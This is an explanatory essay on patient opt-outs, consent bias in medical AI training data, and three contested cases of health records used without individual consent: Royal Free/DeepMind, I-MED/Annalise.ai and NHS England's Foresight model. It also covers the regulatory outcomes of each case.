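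medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) predicts that a planned publicity campaign would push the opt-out rate towards 20%, the share of people who think they have already opted out. NHS England's participants generally became more comfortable as they learned how the NHS uses and protects data, but they had 18 hours with doctors, researchers and privacy groups, while most people will see only a headline. Headlines may affect opt-outs less than people say. Among those who recalled news about Palantir, the US company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay out, but the actual rate rose by only about 0.2 percentage points between November 2024 and May 2026.

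### Who is missing from the data

Consent bias occurs when the people who refuse to share their data differ from those who agree, so the model learns from a distorted sample. *Which demographic characteristics are associated with willingness to take part* describes a UK study in which 74% of participants agreed to share their data with the NHS, universities and other organisations. South Asian participants were 15% less likely to agree than white participants. People with at least A levels, the exams British pupils take at 18, were 13% more likely to agree than those whose highest qualifications were from exams taken at 16. These people had already joined a study, so the differences may be larger among patients in general.

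The groups missing from the data differ between countries. In the Canadian survey, white and Black respondents were less comfortable than those of Asian origin with the use of de-identified data without consent. Women and people on low incomes were also less comfortable. A developer therefore cannot assume that a correction for missing groups in one country will work in another.

Even a low opt-out rate can distort a model if patients opt out because of the disease itself. Suppose 240 of 10,000 former smokers develop lung cancer, which is the 2.4% rate that Raghu and colleagues found. If 5% of the healthy people opt out but 20% of those with cancer do, the overall opt-out rate is 5.4%, about the same as England's. The remaining data contain 192 cancers among 9,464 people, or 2.0%. A model trained on them would underestimate everyone's risk by about a sixth. Its AUROC, the usual test, might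 not reveal the problem, because the model could still rank patients correctly.

If 5% of both groups opted out instead, the developer would lose 12 cancers and the rate would stay at 2.4%. How many people opt out therefore matters less than why they do. Developers can correct for the loss of women in their forties by giving more weight to those who remain, because they know how many have left. They can correct for people who left because of a diagnosis only if someone counts them.

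Losing patients harms a model more when many of them come from one group, because the model then has few examples of how disease appears in that group. One of Wei and colleagues' sepsis models missed many more cases after they removed about a third of the patients, including nearly all the Hispanic patients. England's opt-out removes far fewer people, but 26% of the participants in the UK study did not agree to share. Specific consent could therefore harm a model's accuracy more than an opt-out would, especially for groups with little reason to trust the hospital.

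Researchers disagree with campaigners about whether opt-outs have done any damage so far. Tazare warns of smaller samples and unpredictable errors in estimates of how common a disease is. medConfidential replies that any serious harm would have shown up in work with the national pandemic dataset, and that researchers would have complained loudly. That is fair evidence against a large effect on national averages, but weaker evidence about small groups, because researchers usually can't see the records of people who opted out and so can't tell how their results would have changed.

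### When patients keep things from their doctors

A patient who distrusts the system can also protect herself by telling her doctor less. In a US government survey in 2011 and 2012, about 12% of adults said they had withheld information from a health professional because they worried about the security of their records. Other US surveys have found that most people have kept something relevant from a clinician, but usually to avoid judgement or a lecture. These surveys don't show that sharing records for research makes patients say less. To find out, researchers would have to compare what patients disclose before and after they learn that developers use their records.

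If sharing does have this effect, an opt-out would only partly prevent it, because so many people don't know they can opt out. The effect would harm patients' care as well as research. If Doyle hid her years of smoking, her doctor would have no reason to offer her lung cancer screening. Her record would later enter the training data as a case of lung cancer in someone who had never smoked.

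## Three projects that used records without individual consent

Most patients never learn which projects use their records. None of the three projects below asked patients for consent, and in each case journalists or doctors objected publicly and a regulator had to respond. In England, a hospital trust gave identifiable records to Google's DeepMind for a kidney app, and researchers trained a model called Foresight on the records of almost the whole population. In Australia, the imaging company I-MED gave scans to an AI developer.

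### Royal Free and DeepMind

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can miss until it is serious. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to have DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, build an app to detect it earlier. The app, Streams, sends an alert to a doctor's phone when a patient's blood test suggests kidney injury.

The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people, going back five years. An alert has to name the patient, so DeepMind received the records in identifiable form. Most of these people were not being treated for a kidney problem. The safeguards were security measures and a contract that let DeepMind use the records only on the trust's behalf and barred it from combining them with Google's other data.

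The trust did not ask patients or write to them about the transfer. It argued that Streams was part of their care, for which doctors can rely on implied consent. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the agreement in spring 2016. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the NHS on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, told the trust that implied consent was the wrong basis. DeepMind had received the records to test the app, and patients would not have expected the trust to share them for that.

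After a year-long investigation, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found in July 2017 that the deal had "failed to comply with data protection law", as reported in The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The ICO held the trust responsible, not DeepMind, because the trust had not told patients enough and had not shown why a safety test needed 1.6 million records. It did not fine the trust, which promised to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The two organisations had already replaced the 2015 agreement.

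The Streams app used a fixed formula that the NHS had issued to hospitals. It was not trained on NHS records, although people often describe this case as one in which Google trained an AI on them. For most patients, the formula divides the latest level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, by an earlier level, and a ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert. If a patient's creatinine rises from 70 to 112 micromoles per litre, for example, the ratio is 1.6 and the doctor gets a message. The formula uses no results more than a year old, though older records might help a doctor who is reading the alert.

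The confusion is understandable, because DeepMind and the trust had also discussed machine learning research. In 2019 DeepMind published a model that predicts kidney injury up to two days ahead, but it trained that model on de-identified records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Why the Prismall claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He used a procedure that lets one person represent many others who haven't signed up, provided they all have the "same interest" in the claim.

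That condition caused the claim to fail. The 1.6 million records differed greatly, and a judge could not examine each one, so Prismall asked only for the minimum that every patient would be owed, whatever their record contained. The claim was therefore only as strong as the weakest case in the group. That patient might have visited once for a minor complaint, or might have already talked about the visit in public. The High Court ruled in May 2023 that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning and threw the claim out. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

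A patient whose record showed HIV or an overdose might have had a much better case suing alone, but few people would pay for a lawyer to bring one. Matt Dinerstein's American lawsuit over the University of Chicago's records failed for a different reason, the lack of a concrete injury. Both claims ended before a court had ruled on whether the hospital had shared the records lawfully.

### I-MED and Annalise.ai

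I-MED is Australia's largest imaging company, with 250 clinics that carry out more than 6 million procedures a year. It set up Annalise.ai as a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai to build software that helps radiologists find disease in scans. According to the Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC, I-MED gave Annalise.ai just under 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of radiologists' reports between April 2020 and January 2022. A study is one complete imaging session, so the studies could represent nearly five years of I-MED's work at its current rate.

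I-MED took six steps to de-identify the data:

1. It separated the data it was going to share from its main records.
2. It scanned the records with text recognition software.
3. It hashed names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers, which means replacing each with a scrambled code.
4. It moved dates to a random date within a set number of years.
5. It merged some details into large groups so that unusual patients would not stand out. A 103-year-old, for example, might appear only as someone over 85.
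6. It blacked out text in and around the edges of the images, where scanners often print the patient's name.

How well some of these steps protect patients depends on details that the regulator did not publish. Hashing the same patient number always gives the same code, which keeps a patient's scans together. But anyone who knows the method can hash every possible patient number and look for matches, unless the method includes a secret value. In 2016, researchers reversed the Australian health department's encryption of doctors' numbers, which had a similar weakness. The fourth step kept the time between a scan and a later diagnosis only if I-MED moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount.

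The contract also barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. It required the company to store the data securely and to tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake.

I-MED did not notify patients or ask for their consent. A press release about the joint venture had mentioned training on "millions of labelled anonymised imaging data", but few patients would have read it. After news reports about the project on 19 September 2024, the regulator began inquiries with all three companies.

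### Why the Australian regulator took no action

Australian privacy law covers information about people who are "reasonably identifiable". The OAIC generally treats information as not personal if identifying someone would be so difficult or expensive that there is almost no chance of it happening, even if it remains possible. The regulator also considers who holds the data, so the contract and the separation of the two companies' computer systems counted in I-MED's favour, along with the six steps.

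On 31 July 2025 Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind announced she was satisfied that the risk was low enough. This also resolved the complaint about consent, because Australia's limits on secondary use apply only to personal information. For health data, those limits normally require consent or a purpose directly related to the original one. Kind therefore did not have to decide whether training a commercial product is directly related to taking a patient's X-ray.

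Annalise.ai found what the regulator calls "a very small number" of cases in which de-identification had failed and the company had received personal information. It reported them to I-MED, and the companies then deleted or de-identified the material. Kind considered these incidents minor and well handled, which seems reasonable for data held by one company under contract. But she did not publish the number, and an error rate of one in a million would still affect about 30 of the nearly 30 million studies.

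The inquiry was also limited. The regulator's staff looked at samples supplied by I-MED and Annalise.ai and found nothing identifying in them. In its separate statement closing the inquiries, the OAIC says that it did not open a formal investigation or compel anyone to produce documents, and that its decision does not endorse I-MED's practices. It nevertheless presents the case as an example of good practice, so other companies will probably copy the method.

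Someone checking sample scans can see whether a name is still visible, but not whether a program could match a scan to another image of the same person. None of the six steps alters the lungs and ribs that Packhäuser and colleagues' network used to recognise patients. To identify patients this way, Annalise.ai would have needed named scans for comparison, which its part-owner, I-MED, had. Keeping the two companies' systems apart was therefore one of the most important safeguards.

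The regulator examined the data but not what the trained model might reveal, for example through membership inference. The contract stopped Annalise.ai from passing on patients' data, but the venture was meant to supply the model to others. The risk may be small with such a large and mixed group of patients, but the European Data Protection Board would expect a developer to test for that risk before calling the model anonymous.

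### Foresight

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as Comet does with Epic's records in the US. Researchers at King's College London and University College London first built it with records from two NHS trusts. Patients at one of them, South London and Maudsley, could opt out of having their anonymised data used, according to *Foresight* (2022).

The researchers then trained a national version inside NHS England's secure research environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events of 40,000 types between November 2018 and December 2023. But the researchers' slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025) give about 8 billion events, and their poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Although the figures may come from counts at different stages,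 a patient in England could not tell from them whether her record was included.

The safeguards were stricter than in the other two cases. Only approved researchers could use the records, and neither the records nor the trained model could leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its results. NHS staff had to check any results before the researchers could take them out.

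If patients heard about the project at all, it was through a publicity campaign in May 2025, after training had begun. Some of the publicity overstated how anonymous the data were. NIHR UCLH BRC, a research centre that supported the work, wrote in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that "personal information has been stripped away" from the records, although they still contained each patient's sequence of diagnoses and treatments.

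The data included general practice records that NHS England began collecting in 2020 for Covid research. The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO about this in July 2025, in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*. It says that the collection left out patients who had opted out at their general practice, but that NHS England, under a pandemic exception, did not apply the national data opt-out. The researchers could therefore have trained Foresight on the records of people who had registered only a national opt-out.

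### The general practitioners' objection

General practices are legally responsible for their patients' records, so their representatives had reason to expect NHS England to consult them. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that nobody had told it about the use of Covid research data to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said, "We want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

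NHS England replied that a group representing general practitioners had reviewed the agreement behind the project, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Both statements can be true, because the agreement covered a whole programme of research on Covid and heart disease, run by a data centre within the charity Health Data Research UK. The group advised on the agreement on 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021, according to a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Baroness Merron (2025), in *NHS*. medConfidential dates the Foresight project to 2023, so the group could not have considered it.

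A board set up by the programme approved each project, and NHS England's representative on the board had to agree. In a second answer, *Medical Records*, Merron (2025) confirmed that the independent groups that advise NHS England on data requests did not review individual projects. She also dated the pause to 29 May 2025, a few days before it became public.

NHS England could have told practices about Foresight in advance. In the month Foresight was publicised, it wrote to them about opening OpenSAFELY to non-Covid research, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

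### The researchers' case

The researchers wanted national data because smaller collections contain too few people from minority groups or with rare diseases. Chris Tomlinson of University College London, one of the project's leaders, argued that a model can benefit all patients only if its training data cover all their conditions. The argument is sound in principle. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 570 cases among 57 million people, but only ten among one million.

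They had also followed the approval process they were given, which included a review by members of the public. Their announcement, NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), stated that the data were available for Covid research and that the model was "currently restricted to COVID-related research". They said openly that they hoped to widen its scope later. Because the model never left the secure environment, NHS England could stop the work at once without recovering any copies.

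It is harder to say whether Foresight counted as Covid research. Its official title described a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the announcement was about predicting heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses. Covid affected all of these, so a general model of 40,000 kinds of medical event could qualify, but so could almost any prediction about health in those years. General practitioners who supplied records in an emergency could reasonably have understood the limit to Covid research more narrowly.

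### medConfidential's criticisms

medConfidential makes three main claims: that the data were identifiable, that the approval process was too weak, and that the researchers had no results to support their publicity. The group has a long-standing dislike of Health Data Research UK, and its writing on the subject is often angry. Some of its points can be checked.

To show that patients could be identified, the paper gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The records leave out her children's birth dates but, according to the paper, keep the dates of her maternity care. Anyone who recognised those dates could read the rest of her history. The arithmetic supports this if the dates are exact. The data cover about 1,890 days, and there are nearly 400 million ways to choose three dates in that period that are at least 280 days apart. Even if 100,000 women had three births in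 those years, hardly any two would share all three dates. But only an approved researcher could have carried out this search, and the secure environment is meant to deter it. So although the example shows that the records were identifiable, it doesn't show that anyone was likely to identify the woman.

The evidence on approvals is stronger. After the pause, NHS England ended the programme's power to approve its own projects and sent the pending ones to its independent advisory group. medConfidential, citing the group's minutes, reports that the group did not support most of them at first. In a later post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential says most needed improvement before they were acceptable. This suggests the programme's board had been less demanding than NHS England's usual reviewers. This evidence doesn't show that the advisory group would have rejected Foresight, which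 never went before it for approval.

The claim about results comes from a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026. In the passages medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure its predictions of Covid outcomes. They had not asked to export any results before the pause, so the preprint has no accuracy figures. Yet NHS England says in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The researchers have published results from the two trusts, but those don't show how well the national model works. The project has given the public no evidence of how much the extra data, from the records of 57 million people, helped.

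### What the regulator decided

NHS England's data protection officer began a review in June 2025. NHS England's advisory group received a verbal update that August, but the minutes (NHS England, 2025) don't record what it said. In September the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when it answered a request for it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

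The fullest public account of the ICO's conclusions is medConfidential's. It says Health Data Research UK told the ICO that NHS England had made the decisions about access. It says the ICO agreed that NHS England was legally responsible, which removed the basis of the complaint against Health Data Research UK, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. The ICO also found, according to medConfidential, that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential says the investigation report does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check this summary or see how the ICO reconciled its findings.

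medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what the charity told the ICO. The preprint directs people who want access to the data to the charity's data centre, and credits one of its authors with having "coordinated approvals". This is weak evidence, because an organisation can handle applications without having the final say, and Merron told Parliament that NHS England's representative had to approve every project.

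The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about the preprint. By then the government had changed the rule at the centre of the dispute and authorised the use of the pandemic records for other purposes. A similar project might therefore be allowed under the rules today, although the patients and practices supplied those records under the earlier promise.

### Identifiability, purpose and who decides

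| | Royal Free | I-MED | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were names removed? | No | Yes, with a few errors | Yes |
| Who held the records? | DeepMind | Annalise.ai | NHS England |
| Were they meant to train a model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone notify patients individually? | No | No | No |
| What was the main dispute? | Purpose and notice | Identifiability and consent | Purpose and who decided |
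| What happened? | The ICO found a breach of the law | The regulator closed its inquiries | NHS England paused the project |

Better de-identification would have settled only part of these disputes. The Royal Free could have tested Streams on fewer records, or on invented ones, but the working app had to identify patients whose kidneys were failing. The objection was that patients did not know about the test. The general practitioners' complaint about Foresight would have applied even if the data had been perfectly anonymous, because they had supplied the records for Covid research and nobody had asked them about any other use.

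I-MED is the exception, because its legal case depended only on whether patients could be identified. Once the regulator accepted that the data were not personal, patients had no right to be notified and no say over what the data were used for. UK law might have been stricter, because the ICO treats anonymising records as a use of personal data. A UK company would therefore need a lawful basis for that step even if the finished file were anonymous.

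Foresight had the strictest technical safeguards of the three projects, but it was the one that stopped. No company received a record and the model stayed under NHS control, whereas I-MED sent millions of scans to a business it partly owned. General practitioners could demand a pause in Foresight because they were an organised group with legal responsibility for the records, and some of the data came from them. I-MED's patients had no such group to object for them. I-MED controlled its own records and had a financial interest in sharing them, so no independent body had to agree before the scans left.

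This is a good argument for requiring someone outside a project to approve its purpose, as England already does for many data requests. According to medConfidential, the Foresight programme's own board took about a month on average to decide on a proposal. An independent review might have taken longer, but the delay would have been small compared with the pause, which has lasted more than a year and kept a trained model from being evaluated.

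### The projects nobody complained about

These cases became known because a magazine obtained a contract, reporters wrote about a company, and a research team publicised its own work. They are not a representative sample of projects that use records without consent, so they can't be used to estimate how often such projects go wrong. If the Foresight team had not sought publicity, the general practitioners might not have learned of the project for years.

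Many projects attract no attention. Merron's answer to Parliament lists 71 under the same agreement as Foresight, on subjects such as strokes, diabetes and Covid in pregnancy. Nine were complete, 61 were using data, and only Foresight was on hold. The other 70 had the same kind of approval, and the independent groups had not reviewed them individually either.

Nobody had checked the other 70 projects to the same standard as the paused one, so the failure rate can't be taken as 1 in 71, or 1.4%. Most of them may have been the kind of Covid research that practices expected, since many of their titles describe a specific question about the disease. Others may have stretched the agreement without anyone noticing.

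The projects that drew no controversy may also have produced most of the benefits. A study that finds which patients need earlier treatment rarely makes news for its use of data, but a privacy dispute does. Judging the practice by its scandals would therefore exaggerate its harms, though a lack of complaints doesn't show that a project was harmless. medConfidential asked NHS England to audit every project that had used the pandemic records. Auditing even a random sample, and publishing what each project did, what patients could have known and what came of it, would allow a fairer judgment.
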